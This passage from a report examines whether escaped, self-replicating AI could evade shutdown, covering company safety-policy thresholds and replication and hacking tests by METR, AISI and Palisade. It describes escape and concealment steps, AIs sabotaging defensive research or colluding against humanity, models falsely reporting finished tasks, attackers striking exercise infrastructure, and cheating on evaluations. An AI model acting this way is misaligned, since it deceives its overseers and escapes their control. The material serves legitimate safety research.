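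Buterin also expects computer security to favor defenders in the long run, because software companies could use AI to find flaws in their programs before releasing them. He supports this with a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI tool, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. He concedes that a superintelligent bug finder available only to attackers would find many flaws in the short term, so his argument depends on defenders having similar tools.

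Buterin would rather make targets harder to attack than hunt down every attacker, since a system of universal surveillance could itself fall under a powerful AI's control. Kokotajlo argues that targets can't always be protected this way. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armor. Escaped AIs call for some of both approaches. Better security would keep them from breaking into new machines, but someone would still have to find any copy already running on a server it pays for.

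### Whether anyone builds the tools in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead, though he had not yet read Buterin's essay when he commented. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after the Covid-19 pandemic, governments did not end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses against the next outbreak.

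Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on the AI being superintelligent. It may matter more for weaker systems, because simple precautions could stop a mediocre escaped AI, but only if someone has already taken them. Bernardi and colleagues expect some adaptation by default, but think enough adaptation will require foresight and considerable investment.

However, defenders have stronger incentives in computer security than in either of Yudkowsky's examples. A company loses money when intruders use its chips or lock its files, so companies already pay for protection. It is much less clear who would pay for a chatbot that treats delusions caused by other chatbots. The incentive is weakest when an escaped AI behaves like a good customer, because a hosting provider gains nothing by investigating an account that pays on time. Detecting such an AI may therefore require a legal duty or public money.

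### A lead of six months

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan of attack, and that a friendly AI could help people prepare quickly enough. But he doubts that a friendly AI would be close enough in capability to the most advanced AI. If the AIs defending humanity were six months behind a hostile superintelligence, he fears they would lose, because the stronger AI would sabotage their defenses or find a strategy they had not thought of. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

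Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because both a takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would take years, so a short delay at the start need not decide the outcome. He also thought Buterin's argument made it much better news if even one company learned to build trustworthy AI, and counted against merging all advanced AI development into a single project. In Kokotajlo's account of the scenario's bad ending, the leading companies buy, work with or crush their competitors, so no independent defender is left to catch up.

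Their disagreement is mostly about superintelligence, since six months matters so much only if AI is improving extremely fast. If the escaped AI has roughly human ability, the delay may help the defenders. Its weights stay the same unless it can retrain itself or steal new ones, while the developer's next model may be ready within months. Kokotajlo's worry still applies to the time between the release of a better defensive tool and its use by a small hosting company or a hospital. If that takes two years, the escaped AI could keep taking over machines even though defenders have a better model.

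### Defensive tools from untrustworthy AIs

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that in the *AI 2027* scenario, AIs produce all the defensive technology Buterin counts on, and the best AIs are all on the same side against humanity. If one invention could stop the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thought Buterin's hopes required many more independent AIs. Even hundreds of companies might not provide that, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data.

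Davidson did not answer Demski directly, but he discussed sabotaged research with Kokotajlo. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the check would help. Kokotajlo expected the AI to run many impressive defensive projects but leave out the few that would stop it, and he expected people to disagree about whether the omission meant anything.

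Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, argued that several untrustworthy superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why none of them would make a deal with people instead, since a single defector could expose all the others. He thought people could make more credible promises than the AIs, because people have legal institutions they are committed to upholding, while the AIs would be planning to break the law. Finnveden favored offering such deals but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected that, at some level of AI ability, people would no longer be able to judge which AIs were telling the truth.

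A secret alliance among all the best AIs is a problem that arises with superintelligence, or something close to it. For weaker systems, the danger is that the AI searching for an escaped model may be a copy of it. The searcher could share the escaped model's blind spots and overlook the hiding places that the escaped model prefers. It might also be unwilling to help shut down its own copies. Defenders could use a model from another company, although Demski's point about similar training suggests that this would only partly solve the problem. They could also use an older model that they trust more, though it would be somewhat less skilled.

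### Defenders who must obey the law

Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises public awareness of AI risk, doubts that LeCun's good AI would be allowed to stop the bad one. The owner of an obedient AI is liable for what it does, so the AI has to stay within the law. An escaped AI can hire people with stolen money and run on any server it hacks, but a defensive AI may need the server owner's permission before it touches that server. Without that permission, perhaps only an AI working for the police could act, and only if the escaped AI was breaking the law.

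Barten grants that defenders have advantages of their own. They can raise money openly, hire staff, speak to the public with some credibility and get help from the authorities. He leaves open which side gains more overall.

The legal objection applies to escaped AIs at every level of ability, and Davidson did not respond to it. It may affect the outcome most for moderately skilled AIs, which defenders would have the tools to defeat but might have to wait for permission to use them. That wait would add to the removal time, however fast the tools are.

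Barten also warns that many layers of defense are useless if success in one area, such as making an extremely deadly pathogen, is enough for an AI to take over. That warning is about AIs powerful enough to take over. Evading shutdown is different because a running copy needs several things at once, such as hardware and concealment, and defenders can stop it by taking away any one of them.

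## The case for using replication tests as an alarm only

A third group would keep a fixed replication test but conclude less from a positive result. A developer would test every new model the same way, however strong the world's defenses were, so the test would not have to assess hosting providers or police. If a model passed, the developer would have to investigate whether it was dangerous.

### A benchmark or a threat model

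In his 2024 reply to Segerie, Ngo also explained why developers test for replication if it is an unlikely route to catastrophe. He wrote that researchers had introduced it primarily as a benchmark rather than as a threat model. A threat model describes how a harm would come about, while a benchmark only has to measure something that tends to accompany the harm. Ngo thought that replication roughly correlates with other dangers and is easier and more concrete to measure. He added that people had since lost sight of the distinction, and that "Paul" (presumably Paul Christiano, who founded the research center that METR grew out of) regretted how far they treated replication as a threat in itself.

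If replication is the threat, a model that passes the test could become like the endemic virus Segerie describes, and the strength of the defenders matters a great deal. If replication is a benchmark, a pass suggests the model has become good at long, complicated tasks in general, which makes several other dangers more likely. Outside defenders can do little about some of these dangers, such as sabotage inside the company that built the model.

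Greenblatt agreed with Ngo that replication is not a compelling threat on its own, but he gave the test a larger role, calling it "a reasonable threshold to use to (somewhat) bound danger". Much like Wijk, he thought a developer that can rule out replication has mostly ruled out fairly direct danger. If it can't, he thought, the model would need only moderate skill at improving itself or training a successor for the situation to look reasonably scary. He expected testers to struggle to rule out that skill, because an AI could improve itself in many ways.

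After a positive replication result, therefore, a developer can no longer rely on its simplest safety argument, that the model isn't capable enough. It needs a different argument, perhaps about the model's behavior, the company's monitoring or defenders outside the company. Greenblatt did not say what a developer should do while it looks for one.

The correlation that Ngo relies on could also weaken. Another participant in the discussion expected companies to let their AI rent servers and start new copies of itself, because this saves staff the trouble, while keeping the ability to shut down copies that malfunction. A company that trained a model for this routine work would make it better at replication without making it much better at hacking or research. The alarm would then go off for ordinary business software. It could also fail to go off when it should, since a model that gives dangerous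 advice about pathogens may be very bad at renting a server.

### Replication as a trigger

AI companies have tried several versions of this idea in their safety policies, where each company sets out which abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When METR first compared the policies in August 2024, the abilities with thresholds included autonomous replication.

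Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Early signs of self-replication were one of the triggers for ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and included replication in a category called model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the time that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

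Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set a more exact threshold. A model reached "Autonomy level 1" if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind reasoned that such a model could adapt to many harmful uses and expand its activity without running short of resources. Its concern was people misusing a model, and it warned that the activity might be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped bad actors supported it.

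The company also planned a set of easier tests that a model should pass well before it reached the threshold. The tests had to give warning while the model was still short of the threshold by at least three months of fine-tuning or a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power, data and better methods. If a model passed, the company would draw up a response plan. If the right safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add further measures such as more precise tests. This framework therefore had both a fixed threshold and an alarm meant to give the company time to prepare for it.

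### Three companies change their policies

Within six months, between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies stopped using replication as a trigger.

Anthropic was the first to act. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes version 2.0 of its policy as reclassifying replication as a "checkpoint" that does not require ASL-3 safeguards. The policy's wording is slightly different. Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic regarded this as a step toward automated AI research and toward other abilities that might deserve similar attention, such as autonomous replication. If a model had not reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would consider that enough to rule out the more advanced research ability.

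This is close to Greenblatt's bounding argument, but uses a general test of software skill instead of a replication test. The consequence also became softer, since Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" its ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. The passage explains why an early checkpoint is useful but not why replication should no longer be a trigger. It does not mention outside defenders, and the security standard concerns how Anthropic protects its own weights.

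Google DeepMind explained in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it had removed the autonomy category because a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse by people, the company's threat models suggested that a replicating model needed no extra deployment safeguards and that fairly modest security, the second level on a scale developed by RAND, would be adequate. The company did not cite any improvement in the world's ability to find and remove escaped copies.

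Under the new section, the company checks whether a model has enough reasoning ability and stealth that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control. The first safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Monitoring may help prevent an escape, but the company could not monitor a copy already running on somebody else's machine.

OpenAI's change is the best documented. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI sets thresholds for it and requires safeguards when a model crosses them. Replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said the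 threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny given to Tracked Categories.

OpenAI's definition also leaves little in the category. A model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be able to do this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories. A model that spread by breaking into well-defended servers, for example, would probably fall under cybersecurity. To qualify, a model would have to cause a disaster by replicating, without much help from hacking, weapons research or self-improvement, and even Wijk declined to defend a claim that a model could do something like that.

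Fortune reported that several experts praised the new version for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication, while *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that replication no longer delays a release. Both assessments are fair, because OpenAI gave replication its own category and definition but removed its immediate consequence.

### Later revisions

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes this version as a comprehensive rewrite, built around published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's notes on three later revisions, up to May 2026, do not mention replication.

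Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that, in its judgment, its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a related threshold, for AI research. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. Supporters of an alarm have this kind of review in mind, one that starts before a company is certain that a model has crossed a threshold.

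In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tier called Tracked Capability Levels to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). These abilities matter more for evading a search than for making copies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new levels an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

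### Outside defenders in the policies

The companies relaxed their replication thresholds because they judged that the threat was poorly understood or that another category covered it. The reasons given above do not include better hosting providers, police or security teams, so this history offers little evidence that the companies were responding to improved defenses.

The companies do consider defenders when they discuss hacking. Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that cybersecurity might improve as models became better at attacks, and counted this as a reason against requiring more expensive security for such models. OpenAI worried that a model able to automate attacks might upset the current balance between attackers and defenders, and listed work on better defensive tools among its responses. The companies could apply the same reasoning to escaped AIs. OpenAI's criteria almost require it,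 since they count a harm as irremediable if there is no feasible way to remedy it. Whether the copies of an escaped model can feasibly be removed depends largely on the defenders.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how the company meets its legal obligations, comes closer to a relative threshold. It sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers, and one example of the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI does not specify who would take the countermeasures or how strong they would be, so two testers could reach opposite results with the same model. The framework also calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

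OpenAI uses the document as its public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the safety framework required by California law. The document therefore shows how one company interprets those rules, but it doesn't show what replication threshold regulators would accept. The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control also depends on defenders, because it includes how hard it would be to regain control.

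OpenAI states the alarm view clearly in the same document. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, OpenAI writes, but passing them does not show that it has. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A developer could include weaker defenses among those conditions. It would then have to reassess the model if, say, a large hosting provider stopped checking its customers.

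### When nobody has to respond

The main objection to using the test only as an alarm is that a developer can ignore it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists only one potential response for replication, which is to make it a Tracked Category. A striking test result might therefore change the company's list of risks without changing the model that produced it. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy, another Research Category, more strictly. If a model reaches a high level in any Tracked Category, the company must report on its safeguards against the model acting against human intentions.

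Anthropic's policy shows how the consequence of a test can weaken over time. In less than two and a half years, replication went from being a trigger to being absent from the ASL-3 thresholds, while models became much better at copying themselves. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but the company that has to respond to the alarm also decides what counts as one, and it loses money if it delays a release.

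Governments might not respond either. One participant in the 2024 discussion feared that policymakers would not understand why a positive result mattered. An official who hears that an AI can copy itself might see no reason to worry, since people copy files all the time.

Supporters can answer that a developer should decide its response in advance and leave only the verdict on the model open. OpenAI did something like this for hacking in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it determined that its coming model Astra might have reached the critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. Although it had not yet established this, it began to require monitoring whenever the model ran with tools, and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met stricter security standards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did not announce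 that the model met the threshold until September 1, after further tests, in *Path to Astra*.

So a suspicion was enough to change what the company did. The example doesn't cleanly test thresholds, because the July attack on Hugging Face had already forced OpenAI to tighten its security. Cybersecurity was also a Tracked Category, so OpenAI had written down its responses beforehand, and it had done nothing comparable for replication.

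OpenAI's new monitoring system has an even simpler rule. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that the model is dangerous first, because the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

A developer could respond to a positive replication test in the same way, over weeks rather than minutes, by delaying wider release, and above all publication of the weights, until reviewers had examined the model and the defenses it would face. Since November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Such a review could include replication results, but the developer would still have to decide beforehand which results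 require a delay and who can end it. Outside reviewers would make it harder for the developer to dismiss an inconvenient alarm.

With an automatic delay, the alarm looks much more like a fixed threshold, except that the restriction can be lifted if the developer produces good enough evidence that defenses have improved. That brings back the problem of measuring the world's defenses, which is most serious for open-weight models.

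The alarm will also become less useful as models improve. If every new model passes the replication test, the result no longer helps a developer decide which models need a closer look. The developer would then have to review every model or use a harder test, such as a test of shutdown evasion.

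## What replication and hacking tests show when no defender is present

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether an AI can rent a server, break into one or install a working model on it, nearly always with nobody trying to stop the AI. A test of shutdown evasion would need a pursuer, but these results show which steps of an escape current models can complete on their own and suggest where a defender might be able to interfere.

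### The 2023 study

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of these tests from METR, then called ARC Evals. The team built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each twelve tasks.

Under the 2023 definition, an AI is capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" if it can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition doesn't require it to resist people who want to stop it. Segerie's later definition does, so an AI could meet the 2023 definition and fall well short of his.

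The definition also leaves out stealing the weights from the developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone had already stolen them.

The researchers chose tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed the task in 9 of 48 runs, all on four simple tasks such as finding a password in a set of files or making a phone call through an online service. No agent managed to get a small open-weight model working on a rented server. One agent spent part of a phishing task researching a different person with the same name as its target.

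None of the tasks involves anyone hunting the agent. The closest one requires the agent to make its own software restart automatically after a crash or reboot, which would protect it against accidents. One agent guessed wrongly where its software was running, then typed a command that would have shut itself down if it had guessed right. The agents met resistance only from ordinary website checks, one of which deterred an agent that was signing up for web hosting.

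The researchers' reasons for worrying implicitly involved defenders. They wrote that if an AI could produce large numbers of copies outside human control, evaluators would have to consider what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Copies can run for years only if nobody removes them. Since no agent in 2023 could finish setting up a Bitcoin wallet, it made sense to leave the question of whether anyone would remove the copies for later.

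### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was more systematic in *RepliBench*. It worked backward from an AI replicating across the internet to the abilities this would require, and grouped them into four domains: obtaining the AI's own weights, getting copies running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. Persistence means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for extended periods.

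Twenty families of tasks cover these domains. In one, the model has to sign up for an account with a cloud company, which includes simulated email and text-message verification. In another, it has to copy weights to an outside server past security measures of various strengths. In a third, a copy the model has set up has to set up another copy.

AISI tested each ability separately in a sealed environment, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment companies and cloud providers where possible. This is a sensible precaution, but the real companies would be among the first defenders to meet an escaped AI, and a simulated cloud provider does not review suspicious accounts a week later or respond to calls from the police.

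AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of single attempts scores about 50 percent. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it ignores the consequences of failed attempts. With a real hosting provider, nine failed applications might well get the tenth one blocked.

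All the models failed the identity check, which required a convincing photograph and a matching fake identity document. AISI thought this would keep them out of the traditional financial system unless a person helped them. It also expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests. The models also had trouble getting weights past more realistic defenses and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

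Like Wijk, AISI treats failure as stronger evidence than success, since a model that can do every task separately might still fail when it has to combine them. Even the failures were sometimes hard to interpret, because some models reported finishing a task without having done anything, and some noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue.

The persistence domain comes closest to shutdown evasion. AISI's example is building software to control a network of machines according to a fixed specification. An AI trying to survive a takedown could use that skill, but AISI's description of the test doesn't mention anyone trying to take the network down.

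Success rates on AISI's self-replication evaluations rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI described the tasks as simplified, and its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement was only in controlled environments. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining computing power and money, but weaker at getting copies to run on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

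AISI therefore judged models released up to October 2025 "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Models soon overcame the weakness in copying, at least.

### Palisade's hack-and-copy experiment

RepliBench tests the skills needed for self-replication separately. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested several of them together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. Palisade's agents had to break into machines before copying themselves onto them, whereas the models in earlier experiments already had access.

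Each run used two simulated computers on one server. The agent ran on the first, and the second hosted a website with a security flaw. Palisade gave the agent a single written instruction to break into the second computer, find login details there and install a full copy of a model, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. Nobody helped it after that. Palisade counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered a question.

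| Model | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Other runs | Working copies | Success rate, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
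| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 77 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 0 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Palisade gave the Claude and GPT models the weights of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, to install instead of their own, because these models run on their developers' servers and Palisade reached them over the internet. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at breaking into a computer and setting up a model there. To escape, Claude Opus 4.6 would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's datacenter and find hardware able to run them. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but anyone can already download their weights.

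The success rates exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in about 15 percent of all attempts. Excluding refusals is fair for measuring what a model can do. Refusals are also weak protection for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

The samples are fairly small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true success rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. But the difference from Opus 4, released nine months earlier, is far too big to be due to chance.

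Nearly all of that improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights onto it in only 8. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs but got only 6 copies to answer. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got 29 copies working. The experiment shows that the newer Claude models became much better at the routine engineering that follows a break-in. It can't show whether they are better hackers, because the targets were so easy that even the oldest model broke in every time.

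Moving 119 gigabytes of weights and starting a model on a graphics chip leaves traces that defenders could look for, including a very large file transfer and a sudden load on the chip. But AI companies and their customers routinely do the same things, so an alarm for these signs would be useless on many of the machines an escaped AI would want most.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It saved the state of a computer that an agent had taken over, started the copy there, and pointed it at a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of these second-stage runs and 6 percent of third-stage runs, again without refusals.

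Palisade also tested Qwen3.6-27B outside simulated computers, on four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three cloud companies. It gave the model one instruction on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, that copy did the same to the third, and the next copy reached the fourth. Each target had a different kind of flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and no person intervened. Palisade then ended the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. This was a single successful chain, so it does not provide a success rate.

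Qwen3.6-27B needs only one high-end chip, far fewer than the 160 in Wijk's hidden installation. Such a chip rents for one or two dollars an hour.

The rest of the setup favored the AI. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit, and kept its login details where real websites rarely keep them. None had the usual protections, such as software that limits repeated login attempts or watches for intruders. Every target had a chip large enough to run the model. The instruction gave the target's address, and Palisade had set up each machine in the chain so that the next one was always at that address. In its list of limitations, Palisade writes that the main obstacle for a self-copying AI in the wild is probably finding machines that it can reach and break into and that have suitable chips, a step the experiment did not test.

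Palisade argues that copies would multiply faster than people could respond, since one copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiment and companies have typically needed ten days to notice an intruder. The ten-day figure comes from a security firm's 2024 report on real intrusions, and it may not hold for an intruder that sends a 119-gigabyte file and then keeps an expensive chip busy. Nobody was looking for intruders in the experiment, so it doesn't show how long a copy would last.

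### Networks with nobody on guard

Hacking tests can use much harder targets than Palisade's. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AI models have improved at hacking as quickly as at copying themselves. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that models got further when they used more computing per attempt, with no sign of leveling off. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps,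 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models did about as well on its hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

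These abilities matter for an escaped AI that has no money and has to steal its hardware. AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive software, the model starts with network access, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

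These ranges don't penalize a model for noisy attacks, which may matter as much as the absence of defenders. The model can keep trying until something works. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A model that takes over a range through persistence might be caught within the first hour on a network where someone reads the alerts.

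Alerts help only if the software raises them and somebody reads them. In July 2026, AISI's engineers let AI agents look for weaknesses in a replica of AISI's research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. AISI reported that one of those systems, a basic commercial product, flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. The agents had permission to be there, and a real attack might have looked different. Still, many small companies have nothing better than a basic product.

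AISI said in April that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. In July, it still described its ranges as having no defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts. As of late October, it had not announced results from a defended range on its blog.

### Tests with an active defender

Other researchers have begun to add defenses to their tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark with protective software on some of its machines, found that leading models could already modify their attacks to get past some of that software. But the software follows rules written in advance, so it can't change tactics as a defender could.

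*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against AI defenders. The attacker was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own machines. Defenders could change passwords, block network addresses, stop suspicious programs and disconnect machines. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, whose products the study uses, so they had some interest in AI defenders doing well.

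The first experiments used two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and lasted an hour each. The attacker scored by capturing hidden markers. Without a defender, it captured all 6 markers on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one.

A single defender guarding one machine barely helped. The attacker still captured 4 of 6 markers on the small network by entering through an identical machine next to the guarded one. On the large network it captured between 18 and 21 of 30, depending on which machine the defender guarded. When the researchers put a defender on every machine, or gave one defender control of them all, the attacker captured nothing. The central defender cost less than seven dollars per session.

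On the large network, however, the successful defenders had made every server unreachable. That keeps an attacker out, but a hospital or a shop could not run that way for long. The score counted only the attacker's captures, so defenders lost no points for shutting down the business they were protecting.

The next two experiments used more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, with roughly 15 to 20 machines each. The first imitates a technology company. Without a defender, the attacker gained control of 11 machines in 4 hours and 11 minutes. With Opus 4.6 defending, it gained control of 6 machines in more than 12 hours, but these still included the central system that manages everyone's accounts. Opus 4.6 had changed passwords throughout the network but had not secured the monitoring system, which the attacker used against it. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker gained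 control of 11 machines in under five hours, about the same as with no defender. Four hours in, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own computer.

The defenders won on the second network, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for another six hours and took nothing. It also took nothing when alias2-mini defended the network, but mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other precautions. Many of the measures alias2-mini added were in the wrong place.

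Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare the defended runs, in which the attacker took no machines, with the undefended network, where it eventually took 16. But the attacker had about 48 hours on the undefended network, over several sessions, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, it took only 3 machines. The defenders probably did help, but by less than the drop from 16 to zero suggests. Each combination of network and defender was also run only once, and AI agents can behave quite differently from one run to the next.

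The study's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55 percent, but this omits the weaker defenses in its results, where the attacker took 60 to 85 percent of what was there. The full results suggest that a capable AI defender with access to everything can stop or slow an equally capable attacker, and that a partial or clumsy defense achieves very little.

The defenders had large advantages too. They knew the layout of the network, held the administrator passwords for every machine and, on the two CYBER RANGES networks, started half an hour before the attacker. A company protecting its own network would have most of these advantages, but police looking for an escaped AI on strangers' computers would have none at first and might need weeks to get them.

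The attacker also did not copy itself. The defenders were keeping an intruder out, whereas a takedown has to find copies that are already running. The study's closest task to a takedown was removing old malicious software that was already on both CYBER RANGES networks when the defenders arrived. Opus 4.6 found and removed it on one network but not on the other, where alias2-mini did. That software stayed in place during the search, but an escaped AI might move.

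During development, the researchers also noticed that an attacker that got stuck would sometimes attack the systems running the exercise, including the defender's computer. They had to forbid this in its instructions, which made the exercise easier to run but somewhat less realistic, because a real escaped AI might also attack the defender's computer. Cheating can inflate test scores. In an earlier test, another agent looked up published solutions instead of solving the problems, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its own hacking evaluations.

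### What nobody has measured

Together, these tests cover breaking into a known machine, copying a model onto it and, in a few runs, fighting a defender for control of a network. To estimate whether an AI could evade shutdown, researchers would also need results on at least four other conditions.

- **Finding targets.** Palisade named each target in advance, and AISI's ranges start inside the network. An escaped AI would have to search the internet for machines that it can break into and that have suitable chips, and the search itself might attract attention.
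- **Passing identity checks.** The RepliBench models failed a simple simulated check in 2025. Newer models with better image tools may pass it, but a bank or cloud company can also compare an applicant with official records or ask for a video call.
- **Surviving a search.** No test described here lets copies spread and then sends people, with or without AI tools, to find them. Such a test would need several networks with different owners, since the pursuers' main difficulty is likely to be machines they don't control.
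- **Lasting for weeks.** Palisade's chain ran for less than three hours and the longest contest between an AI attacker and an AI defender for about twelve. Over several weeks, bills come due, owners install updates, and somebody may wonder why a server has become so slow.

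## Whether AI helps those who hide or those who search

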